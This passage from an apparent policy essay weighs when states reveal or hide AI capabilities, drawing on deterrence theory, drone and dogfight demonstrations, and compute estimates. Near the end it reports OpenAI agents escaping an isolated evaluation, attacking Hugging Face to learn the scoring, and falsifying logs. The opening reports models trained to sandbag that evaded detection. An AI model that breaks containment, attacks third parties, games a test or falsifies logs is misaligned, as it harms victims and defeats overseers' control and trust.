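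AISI has also examined whether testers could catch a model that was holding back. In an exercise it reported in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried ten methods of detecting them but could not reliably tell them from the other models. A little extra training on the test task brought out hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been trained to underperform.

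More testing may eventually solve that problem, but it helps little against an owner that wants to hide what its model can do. The owner decides which checkpoint testers receive, which scores to publish and whether to allow tests at all. It can also get a low score without falsifying anything, by testing the model with a basic harness and a small token budget. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the owner was hiding something or just testing badly.

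Companies that are raising money or selling products usually have the opposite incentive, to make their models look capable. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and cited its score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, not the 62.7 percent it earned on the foundation's Standard harness. OpenAI's complaint in July that the same test understated Sol's ability was also in its commercial interest, although the foundation's later results for Astra largely supported the complaint.

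Anthropic faced similar suspicions over Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics accused it of exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's results suggest both that the capability was real, since Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and that Anthropic's lead was brief.

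A company can overstate some of a model's abilities and say little about others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the model's slides, spreadsheets and scientific work. About two weeks later, the British government announced that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a simulated company network for $168. Customers will soon find out whether the spreadsheets are as good as OpenAI promised, but very few can check what the model could do in a cyberattack without its safeguards.

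### Weights that anyone can test

Open weights remove several of these obstacles. A government that has downloaded a model can run it on its own computers, with any harness and as many tokens as it can afford. It can retrain the model to remove safeguards or bring out hidden ability. The developer can't see the tests, switch the government to a weaker version or make the model more cautious for one suspicious account. If two governments disagree about a result, both can repeat the test on the same file.

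Western governments have already tested Chinese models in this way. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though they did less well on The Last Ones. AISI warned that open models might not keep up with the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. In December, the NCSC's Haigh was less cautious, predicting that open models would probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

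A rival that tests published weights can establish a minimum for the developer's capability but not a maximum. Testers can fail to bring out a model's best performance, and someone may later find a harness that makes an old model much more capable. The developer may also have a better model that it has not published. Still, the rival learns more from the weights than from a score that the developer reports about itself.

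A state that published the weights of its strongest model to prove what it could do would also give that model to its rival. The Soviet Union's 1949 nuclear test, by contrast, showed the United States that the Soviets had a bomb without giving anyone else one.

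## When does a state gain by showing a capability rather than hiding it?

A capability can't influence a rival's decisions unless the rival knows about it, but once the rival knows, it can start working on a defense. Most disclosures give away less than publishing a model's weights does, but the owner still usually loses some of its advantage.

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which may not work at all once an enemy understands them. They contrast a new tank, which still works after the enemy learns of it, with the cyber and electronic methods that the United States has allegedly used against North Korean missiles. If North Korea knew which flaws those methods exploit, it could repair them. The United States could announce that it has such a method without giving details, but North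 Korea would have good reason to suspect a bluff. A demonstration would be more convincing but would also reveal more about how the method works.

American planners have struggled since early in the Cold War with whether to show or hide capabilities. The strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, distinguished demonstrations meant to convey a state's intentions from those meant to show its capability. He thought a show of capability generally carried less political risk but could tempt a government to parade a new weapon. In 1982 an Air Force general asked the RAND Corporation whether revealing hidden capabilities could strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis. The request led to a study by Kevin Lewis (1989). In 2016 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work described the policy this way: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for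 war-fighting advantage." This leaves open which capabilities to reveal.

### A numerical illustration

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points, and one has a capability its rival doesn't know about. That state's chance of winning a war would be 50 percent without the capability, 70 percent with it hidden, and 60 percent once the rival has learned of it and adapted. If there is no war, the rival offers the state a share equal to what it believes the state's chance of winning to be.

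A state that hides the capability gets 50 points if the dispute ends peacefully, because the rival knows of no reason to offer more. If there is a war, it gets 70 points on average. Let *q* be the probability of war. Hiding is then worth 50(1 − *q*) + 70*q*, which equals 50 + 20*q*. Revealing is worth 60 points with or without a war, so it pays if *q* is below 50 percent. The answer changes if the rival can adapt more fully:

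| Chance of winning after the rival adapts | Revealing pays if the probability of war is |
|---|---|
| 60% | below 50% |
| 55% | below 25% |
| 50% | never low enough |

The threshold equals the fraction of the military advantage that remains after the state reveals the capability. For example, if the hidden capability adds 20 percentage points to the state's chance of winning and 10 of them remain after the rival adapts, the threshold is one half. If 5 remain, it is one quarter.

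The example assumes that the rival believes the disclosure, adapts at once and would never have discovered the capability by itself. A rival that needed years to adapt would face a 70 percent chance of defeat in the meantime and might offer more, which favors revealing. The risk that spies will expose the secret anyway also favors revealing. However, other states might copy what they see, which favors hiding.

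The example also leaves out the losses from war and any effect of disclosure on the chance of war. Suppose that war would lower the state's payoff by 20 points and has a 60 percent chance of happening if the capability stays hidden. Hiding is then worth 50 points. If revealing the capability cuts the chance of war to 30 percent, revealing is worth 54 points, although in the simple version hiding is better whenever war is more likely than not. If disclosure instead frightened the rival into attacking, revealing would be worth less.

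### Uniqueness and countermeasures

Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, advise governments to estimate a clandestine capability's uniqueness, meaning whether they could replace it with another way of doing the same military job, and how well the adversary could counter it before they disclose it. They expect states in a long peacetime competition to signal more readily when they can replace the capability and when the adversary may be unable to counter it.

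Two cases from the 1980s show the extremes. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It could have been decisive in a war, but Washington had a strong reason to keep it secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This disclosure risked less because the ability to intercept such conversations was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defense forces, a powerful bureaucracy, were likely to resist switching to expensive new procedures and encryption.

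The longest case in *Conceal or Reveal?* is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War. Submarines with nuclear missiles protect their owner against a surprise attack, because an enemy that can't find them can't destroy them before they fire back. In the 1960s the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret so that the Soviets wouldn't make their submarines quieter. A spy ring then told Moscow, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it lost. Historians usually say the ring was run by John Walker, a Navy communications specialist whom the FBI arrested in 1985. If they are right, American officials kept guarding the secret for years after the Soviets learned it.

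Officials also became more open about the subject. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, examined American statements from 1970 to 1985 and concluded that they may have encouraged the Soviets to expect attacks on their missile submarines in a war. An essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) discussed sending aircraft carriers against the bastions, the protected waters where the Soviets kept many of these submarines. It warned that such attacks would be costly and potentially reckless.

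The United States may have gained from Soviet fears, because Soviet ships and aircraft that guarded the bastions could not threaten Western shipping at the same time. But it is hard to say how much American openness contributed, since the Soviets might have retreated to the bastions even if American officials had said nothing. James Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that Soviet submarines had first sailed close to American shores because their missiles had short ranges. Longer-range missiles let them stay near home, which suited an old Soviet preference for defense.

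A government can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect, and Green and Long report that it apparently also fed them misleading technical information. As of 1988, the CIA had found no sign of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. The disclosure may have strengthened deterrence without giving up the military advantage, although the CIA also thought the Soviets knew enough to focus their research.

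Holmes adds that secrecy can make a weapon less effective, because people who never practice with it under realistic conditions may use it badly. Green and Long describe a related problem in American war games. Many players are not cleared for the most secret programs, so the organizers ask them to trust that unspecified capabilities exist and will work.

### Strength that outsiders cannot judge

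Green and Long ask when a government can safely disclose a capability. In *Signals of strength* (2019), the defense analyst Evan Montgomery considers when it needs to. He argues that military power is often hard to gauge, so a state may have to demonstrate a capability before rivals will fear it or allies will rely on it. The need is greatest in peacetime, when there is no recent fighting to judge by, and for new or immature technology.

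Appearances can mislead even specialists. Holmes recalls that the strategist Edward Luttwak compared Soviet warships, which carried their weapons in plain view on deck, with American ships, which kept missiles inside the hull. The American technology was far better, but the Soviet ships looked more powerful.

Immature technology is also the most likely to disappoint in public, as North Korea's weak first nuclear test did. A government can avoid this embarrassment by waiting until a system works well, but in the meantime its rivals have to guess how capable it is.

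### Strong states that prefer silence

In Fearon's account of war, strong states want to prove their strength but often cannot. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) argues that some strong states can easily prove their strength and still choose not to.

A side can end a confrontation by proving its strength, if the proof is easy to give. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a much smaller Union force at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, would not surrender on the enemy's word, so a Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns. Knowing the army's size did not help Wilder defeat it, and he surrendered.

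A state whose advantage lies in a secret plan or technology has more to lose by revealing it, because its enemy can use the information to prepare. In Lindsey's model, such a state may prefer to fight even though it could reveal its secret freely, be fully believed, and then reach a peaceful settlement.

Suppose a strong state has a secret plan of attack. It has a 62.5 percent chance of winning if the enemy prepares for a different attack and a 50 percent chance if the enemy prepares correctly. Each side would lose 5 percent of what is at stake by going to war. If the state reveals the plan, the model's bargaining rule gives it a settlement worth 50 percent of the stakes. If it keeps the plan secret and the enemy is equally likely to prepare for either attack, its average chance of winning is 56.25 percent. After subtracting the 5 percent loss, fighting is worth 51.25 percent, slightly more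 than the settlement.

Lindsey's modern case is the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, but only 3,000 to 5,000 if they attacked through the desert to the west. Satellite navigation made the desert attack easier, and Iraq could have checked American claims about the technology by buying receivers from civilian suppliers. Washington kept quiet because Iraq, if warned, could have moved troops to meet the attack. This explains the secrecy well, but it is less clear that disclosure would have persuaded Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait.

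A weak state can also gain when an enemy overestimates it. In 1756 Britain greatly overestimated France's preparations to invade across the English Channel, so it kept ships and soldiers at home and left the Mediterranean island of Minorca poorly defended. France seized the island. In Fearon's framework, a state that overestimates its rival tends to offer concessions. Britain instead concentrated its forces at home, which made a French attack on Minorca more attractive.

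Lindsey finds that war is most likely when surprise is moderately valuable. If surprise would be devastating, the uninformed state makes a generous offer to avoid it, and if surprise is worth little, the informed state loses little by revealing its capability and settling. These results depend on both sides knowing the overall balance of forces and the costs of war, which is a strong assumption for a new technology such as AI.

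### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen and colleagues (2024) argue that a well-timed disclosure can persuade a rival to back down, which lowers the probability of war. They reach this conclusion with a formal model built at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The numerical example seems to favor secrecy instead, because war is more likely in a crisis than in ordinary peacetime. Jensen and colleagues identify three reasons to reveal a new capability.

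A state may reveal a new weapon as a substitute for direct military pressure. This requires a large advantage that the rival has not recognized. In a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, under the model, the United States should reveal a secret weapon for this purpose only if it is confident of its superiority, with or without help from allies.

A state may also reveal a capability to reduce risk when the two sides are about equally strong and the rival is gambling. Jensen and colleagues draw this from prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks when trying to avoid a loss. A Chinese leader facing economic decline might gamble over Taiwan, and the United States might make him reconsider by revealing an unexpected weapon. This would work only if the defender had good intelligence about the leader's motives and the leader, despite having been reckless so far, responded sensibly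 to new evidence.

Finally, a state may reveal a capability to compensate for performing badly in another war. Russia's losses in Ukraine lowered Western estimates of its army, which gave Moscow a reason to show off new weapons. But if states tend to reveal weapons for this reason, their rivals may take a sudden disclosure as a sign of weakness.

In all three situations, the rival has to notice the disclosure and change its estimate. The report's crisis examples are mostly hypothetical, so they show how disclosure could work but provide little evidence of how often it does.

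### Which AI capabilities would a state show?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If a state uses one in a demonstration, defenders can find and repair it, sometimes within days. The state then loses nearly all of its advantage, as in the last row of the table above, where a state never gains by revealing the capability. Green and Long's theory also predicts secrecy here. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2021) observes that states have historically guarded code-breaking and electronic warfare techniques especially closely because rivals can counter them quickly.

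An AI system that finds vulnerabilities stays useful longer than any one vulnerability, because it can look for another after defenders repair the first. Mahnken argues that a state can disclose more freely when it can quickly take the next step in the competition. The state could also demonstrate the system on a simulated network, as AISI did with OpenAI's models, without exposing a flaw in any real target. A rival could use its own AI to search for flaws, but repairing thousands of systems takes much longer than repairing one. Green and Long's theory therefore predicts that states will hide individual vulnerabilities but may show that they can find many, particularly if they have more than one system that can do this.

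Proving that something is possible carries a different risk, because rivals may copy it. Once researchers know that an approach works, they can concentrate on it even if its inventor publishes no details. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept its raw reasoning private. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did about as well on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek may already have been working on such a model, so the timing does not prove that o1 guided it.

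Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, debated whether the spread of technology is a problem for Green and Long's theory. If imitation counts as a response, the theory predicts that a state will keep a capability secret as long as a hint would be enough for a rival to catch up. The state is more likely to disclose the capability once the rival already has the idea, or when the rival lacks the chips to use it.

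General research ability is much harder to counter. OpenAI has described a hypothetical world in which, by 2030, AI speeds up progress in detecting submarines tenfold. Ten years of work would then produce a century of advances at the old rate, while navies still relied on submarines designed to serve for decades. A rival could not fix this with a software patch, and might not know which of its other weapons would be vulnerable next.

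Green and Long's theory therefore makes general research ability a good candidate for disclosure. Montgomery's does too, because the technology is new and outsiders cannot easily judge it. However, this ability is hard to show. Published results such as OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts leave too much unexplained. A new way of finding submarines would be more convincing to a rival's navy, but showing it would invite the same countermeasures that the United States feared in the 1960s. A convincing demonstration could also create Fearon's commitment problem, by tempting the rival to attack before it fell further behind.

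In Lindsey's theory, whether a state should reveal a capability depends on whether the information would help its rival prepare. Even a strong state would hide an AI-designed plan of attack or a weapon its AI had produced. It could more safely reveal a general lead in research, which does not tell the rival where to defend. A state with weak AI might also prefer silence if its rival was spending heavily to defend against abilities the weak state didn't have.

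The CSIS model applies to capabilities that a state can show within the days or weeks of a crisis. It fits cyber capabilities better than research capabilities, whose effects may take years to appear. A state with a large, unrecognized lead might demonstrate such a capability instead of moving its forces. Between rivals as closely matched as the United States and China may be, a demonstration would more likely aim to discourage the other side from gambling. A state would have the strongest reason to show off its AI just after its forces had performed badly elsewhere, which is also when its rival would have most reason to doubt what it saw.

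All these theories assume that governments decide what to disclose, but in the United States private companies usually do. A company may be selling a capability before officials have decided whether they want it kept secret.

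## Do public demonstrations of AI work as signals?

Since 2020, governments and companies have displayed AI in simulators, in parades and in war. A rival watching such a display has to ask whether a weaker state could have staged it, whether the system would perform as well under other conditions, and how much outsiders can measure for themselves. A nuclear explosion was hard for a weaker state to stage, and outsiders could measure much of it themselves.

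### Dogfights in a simulator

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, streamed three days of simulated air combat live on YouTube. AI programs from eight teams flew virtual F-16 fighters against each other. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an Air Force instructor with the call sign Banger, who had flown the real aircraft for more than 2,000 hours. The program beat him 5–0 in about ten minutes.

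Because the event was live, DARPA could not run it many times and show only the best result. If Banger and the program had been evenly matched, the program would have won all five fights only about 3 percent of the time. But DARPA had set a task that suited a computer. Aviation Week's *DARPA* (2020) explains that the program had perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft. It did not have to decide when to fire, because an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. Both aircraft also routinely came closer than the 500 feet that training rules require, and Banger said his habit of obeying the rule had held him back. Other conditions helped Banger, who felt none of the strain of hard turns and could change his tactics between fights, while the program could not learn.

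A weaker state could have staged this contest. The flight model was free to download, the teams had less than a year, and one of them had four people. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the program's manager said the goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots, and the agency also wanted to attract AI developers. Impressing foreign governments was not its main aim. The next year, Chinese state media reported that AI was beating Chinese pilots in simulators too. TWZ's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* (2021) found the story plausible and very similar to DARPA's result, although the Chinese air force, unlike DARPA, had not broadcast its fights.

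### From the simulator to a real jet

DARPA and the Air Force then put AI in control of the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), it made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In the final month it practiced dogfighting against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A as monitors but never had to take over.

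A weaker state would have found live AI dogfights much harder to stage, because software that works in a simulator may fail in the air. DARPA (2023) reported some differences between the first live flights and the simulations, but no major problems. The Air Force waited seven months to reveal the dogfights and then declined to say how many the AI had won. Other governments learned that American AI could fly a fighter safely at close quarters, but they could not tell whether it fought better than a human pilot. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024, the risk he took showed real confidence in the software's safety, though not in its combat skill.

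In 2023, Chinese military researchers claimed that AI had beaten a human in a real-life dogfight between two small uncrewed aircraft, one controlled by AI and the other by a person on the ground. According to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, the claim appeared a month after the United States announced AI flights in an F-16. The work had probably begun before that announcement, since a month is a short time to plan, fly and publish such an experiment. The human was also an easier opponent than a pilot in a cockpit, because a person on the ground can't feel the aircraft move.

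The journalist Stephen Chen reported that another Chinese team said its system could train drones for dogfights thousands of times faster than comparable American technology could. The team published its work in a Chinese peer-reviewed journal, so foreign specialists could examine the method, but they could not learn from the paper whether China's armed forces used it.

### The Beijing parade

China displayed about 100 types of military equipment in Beijing on 3 September 2025, in front of Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un. The equipment included drones that could "collaborate autonomously", according to the state news agency's report *March-past of China's V-Day parade begins with flag-guarding echelon* (China Daily, 2025). Officials had said beforehand that all the equipment was in active service (Janes, 2025).

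Foreign analysts disagreed about whether to believe this. In *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*, Aita (2025), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, thought that a new stealth drone that a truck had towed past the stands was very likely entering mass production, partly because of the official assurance. Many Western analysts had not expected China to deploy an earlier version of it at scale before 2029. But an analyst quoted in Domino Theory's *China Showcases Its Military Might With New Vehicles and Drones* recalled that China had paraded another stealth drone, the GJ-11, in 2019 and still had not put it into service in significant numbers. That is a good reason to doubt that the new drone was as close to service as Aita thought.

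Aita could see from the drone's shape that engineers had replaced its two side air intakes with a single one on top. He could not see the software that would let it work with crewed fighters. A shell without any software would have looked the same, so a weaker state could have staged this part of the parade. By contrast, the Soviet air force had to fly its bombers past the crowd to mislead Western observers in 1955.

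The US Air Force took more care when it presented its B-21 stealth bomber in 2022. The organizers banned phones and cameras and controlled the angles from which guests could see the aircraft, as Holmes describes in 19FortyFive's *B-21 Raider Unveiling*. A stealth bomber's shape can give away secrets. Because a drone's shape reveals almost nothing about its AI, China could display the drone publicly with little risk to its software, but the display also proved little about that software.

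### How many drones can one soldier control?

In January 2026 Chinese state television reported a test in which one soldier controlled a swarm of more than 200 drones. According to the report, as summarized in *PLA Watch 14* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026), algorithms divided the work among the drones and switched them between scouting, distracting the enemy and attacking. Engineers at CETC, a state electronics company, claimed that year that one person could control 96 drones, which could finish the mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). The institute found this somewhat more credible because of similar claims by Chinese civilian companies.

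The number of drones per operator is a poor measure of AI. Chinese entertainment companies have flown more than 10,000 drones from a single computer in light shows, in which each drone follows a preplanned path. A military swarm has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio links, shoots some of the drones down and moves the targets. CETC's claim addresses the jamming, but viewers of the video cannot tell whether the signal was off.

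Viewers also can't tell how many attempts failed. Suppose a swarm completes its mission one time in five. If the engineers film ten independent attempts, they have an 89 percent chance of recording at least one success to broadcast.

Morris and colleagues were more impressed that China's armed forces had made drone warfare part of their annual training. Earlier that month, state television had shown a navy unit practicing against several waves of attack drones. Repeating such exercises every year just for show would be expensive, and foreign ships, aircraft and satellites can observe some of them directly.

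### Announcements from Washington

American officials have mostly announced programs and organizations. A Pentagon AI memo in early 2026 revealed six new projects, including Swarm Forge, which is meant to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Breaking Defense found the descriptions brief and broad.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and other autonomous systems across the armed forces. The Pentagon had 11 combatant commands and last added one, for space, in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The new command needed legislation and had a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). An interim team, Project Agincourt, was to spend the year before that developing faster ways for troops, engineers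 and companies to work together. Two weeks after the announcement, Myers and Tucker reported that each service would also set up its own component (*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

Any government can announce a command, so the announcement proved nothing about how well American drones work. It was better evidence of American intentions. The Pentagon will have to staff the command every year, which is an installment cost in Quek's terms, and Beijing can follow much of the debate in Congress over the command's powers and budget. Rivals still have reason to wait for results. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years under a program called Replicator, but it had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

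Hegseth may have told rivals more when he explained that he wanted the command because war was changing "faster than the process to support it". Vincent describes severe bottlenecks in American efforts to buy and deploy cheap drones. A rival has more reason to believe a defense secretary who admits a weakness than one who boasts, although officials sometimes exaggerate a problem to win money for the solution. Frudd (2026) reported that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was "obviously" ahead in the AI race, and President Trump said it was leading "by a lot", but both men could have said so just as easily if it were false.

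### Proof in combat

Hegseth also said that the military would test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat is a much better test than a public demonstration because the enemy tries to make the weapon fail and can count its own losses.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases across five time zones with 117 drones launched from trucks hidden nearby. Spector (2025), in *Is Warfare Becoming More Performative?*, notes that Ukraine immediately published drone footage and explained how it had smuggled the drones in. Commercial satellite photographs showed destroyed bombers, so other governments did not have to rely on Ukraine's account. They could still disagree about the extent of the damage. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials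 estimated about 20.

The attack proved less about AI. Ukraine's security service said that people had flown the drones and that some had continued under AI guidance after losing their signal. Outsiders could not tell how much of the damage was due to the software and how much to skilled pilots, months of smuggling and the Russian practice of parking bombers in the open. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) compares AI to electricity because it works inside other systems rather than as a weapon by itself. Observers of a battle therefore see how well a whole force performs and have to guess what the AI contributed. Lonergan thinks secrecy and the opacity of AI make it especially hard for states to signal by revealing what their AI can do.

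Failures are just as hard to interpret. Morris and colleagues write that Venezuela's Russian air defenses and Chinese radars apparently did not help it detect or deter American aircraft. Some analysts blamed poor integration and training more than the equipment, so Beijing could conclude that its own crews would do better with the same radars.

A success in combat may also be hard to repeat. Spector gives the example of armed ships that Britain disguised as merchant vessels in the First World War. They lured German submarines close enough to sink, until submarine commanders learned to attack from a distance. Ukraine gave up less by publishing its methods because its drone technology changes every few months. Its position had also been getting worse, and Jensen and colleagues argued that states may reveal capabilities to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Spector thinks the gains probably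 outweighed what Ukraine gave up, but concedes that it is hard to know how leaders in Moscow and Beijing interpreted the operation.

A long war gives better evidence of what a weapon can do than a single raid. The Korea Times cites an estimate that drones have caused about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Those casualties come from many attacks under changing conditions, which neither army could have staged for an audience. But people have piloted most of those drones, so the estimate is stronger evidence of what cheap drones can do than of what AI can do.

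### A company withholds its model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to go on general sale. A less capable company could have said the same, but AISI's test results that month made the claim much more credible.

In Washington, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large banks to discuss the cyber risk before the argument over Anthropic's motives had ended. A plausible threat was reason enough to check the banks' defenses, whatever Mythos Preview's exact capabilities. Their reaction shows that an announcement can prompt precautions, but not that a foreign government would give up anything of value because of one.

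Chinese officials had less evidence because Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from using its products since September 2025, so China could not openly test Mythos Preview. It could read AISI's results and perhaps get access to the comparable GPT-5.5. Beijing's public comments are a poor guide to what its analysts concluded, since China may want to play down an American lead or complain about it. China agreed in September to hold AI talks with the United States, but by then OpenAI's models had carried out a real attack, so the agreement does not show how seriously Beijing had taken Mythos Preview.

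### An attack that nobody ordered

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that it had been the target of a cyberattack from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were probably responsible. OpenAI had been running them in a cyber evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated.

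METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that they also falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

This attack was better evidence of cyber capability than most planned displays. OpenAI had not chosen the target or rehearsed the attack, and Hugging Face was a working company rather than a simulation. OpenAI also had strong commercial and legal reasons to avoid such an attack, so it is very unlikely to have staged one as an advertisement. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, so OpenAI did not control the first disclosure. Because human hackers can also break into a company, the evidence about AI came from records of what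 the agents had done, not from the intrusion alone. A foreign government had to rely on what OpenAI and the investigators published from those records, whereas in 1949 the United States had collected its own sample of Soviet fallout.

Nobody chooses an accident in advance, but the public hears only about accidents that someone notices and reports. A single case also doesn't show how often agents would succeed, because outsiders don't know how many other attempts failed. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and a second breach makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

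Foreign governments could infer much less about how the United States might use such agents in a conflict. Hugging Face lets the public upload files and run programs on its computers, so it is probably easier to attack than a closed military network. The agents also belonged to a company, so the US government would need access to them, as well as enough computing power to run them and good intelligence about its targets.

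The government would also need to control them. A commander has to be able to choose a target, hold an attack back and stop one that has begun. OpenAI's agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its agents. Lonergan points out that deterrence also requires reassurance, because a rival has little reason to hold back if it expects to suffer anyway. She warns that autonomous systems can undermine that reassurance if their owner can't easily call them off. After July a rival had good reason to believe that American agents could do serious damage, but also to doubt that anyone could direct them reliably.

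Accidents may also reveal more about one country than another. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted by VOA, said both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Until they do, outsiders will mostly learn of an accident when a victim or a company chooses to publicize it. If few accidents in China become public, American analysts will not know whether Chinese models are less capable, their developers contain them better, or the accidents have stayed secret.

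## How well can the United States and China judge each other's progress?

Governments choose what to demonstrate, and accidents are rare, so Washington and Beijing learn about each other's AI mostly by watching developers at work. Developers buy chips, build data centers, hire researchers, publish papers and release models, and outsiders can observe much of this.

### What outsiders can observe

| Sign | What it shows | What it misses |
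|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing power a company or country can use | What the chips are for, and chips that buyers smuggle or rent abroad |
| Data centers and their power supply | Where large sites are, when they open and roughly how much computing they hold | Who uses a site, and whether for training models or serving customers |
| Staff movements | Which organizations are gaining expertise | What the new staff work on |
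| Research papers | Methods that a developer was willing to publish | Methods that it keeps secret |
| Released models | The least that a developer could do at the time | Stronger models that it has kept |
| Training on a rival's outputs | That a developer is learning from the rival's model | How much this has helped |

A large chip order is easy to misread. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The company intends to use them for inference (running finished models for users) and has no current plans to train models on them. An analyst who knew only about the order could mistake it for preparations to train a much larger model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical error, in which American officials see China stockpiling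 chips and conclude that it is surging ahead when it is really preparing a national cloud service.

Chinese companies also use chips outside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, ServerNews reports. About a million of those are in foreign data centers that Chinese companies use remotely, so a satellite search of China would miss more than a fifth of the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses this remote computing unless it has a system for identifying the customers. Even an accurate count can mislead, because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. Epoch AI, a research institute, expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

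The most serious gap in what each country can see of the other's progress concerns algorithms. AI Frontiers warns that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much as chips. A new training method may exist only as code that a few people have seen. If it halves the computing needed to train a model, a data center can train twice as many such models and look no different in satellite images. Outsiders may learn of the method only when the developer publishes it or releases a model that uses it.

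### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power a data center has by examining its cooling equipment. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat limits how many chips a building can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives three formulas:

IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and IT overhead)

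H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of one chip / speed of an H100)

IT power is the electricity the computers use. The overheads allow for heat from lighting and power supplies, and for the electricity other parts of the servers and network use.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Four buildings there have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the capacity is in use, because that is the reported share of server racks occupied in the wider district. All four buildings would then use about 217 megawatts. Three were operating by August 2026, with an estimated 170 megawatts.

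Satellite images don't show which chips the site uses. Epoch AI infers them from Huawei's sales, and Xataka reports the estimate as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. The site's power works out to roughly 1,500 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the other equipment. A 910C is about 76 percent as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs together have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI's total for the site is 81,000 H100 equivalents.

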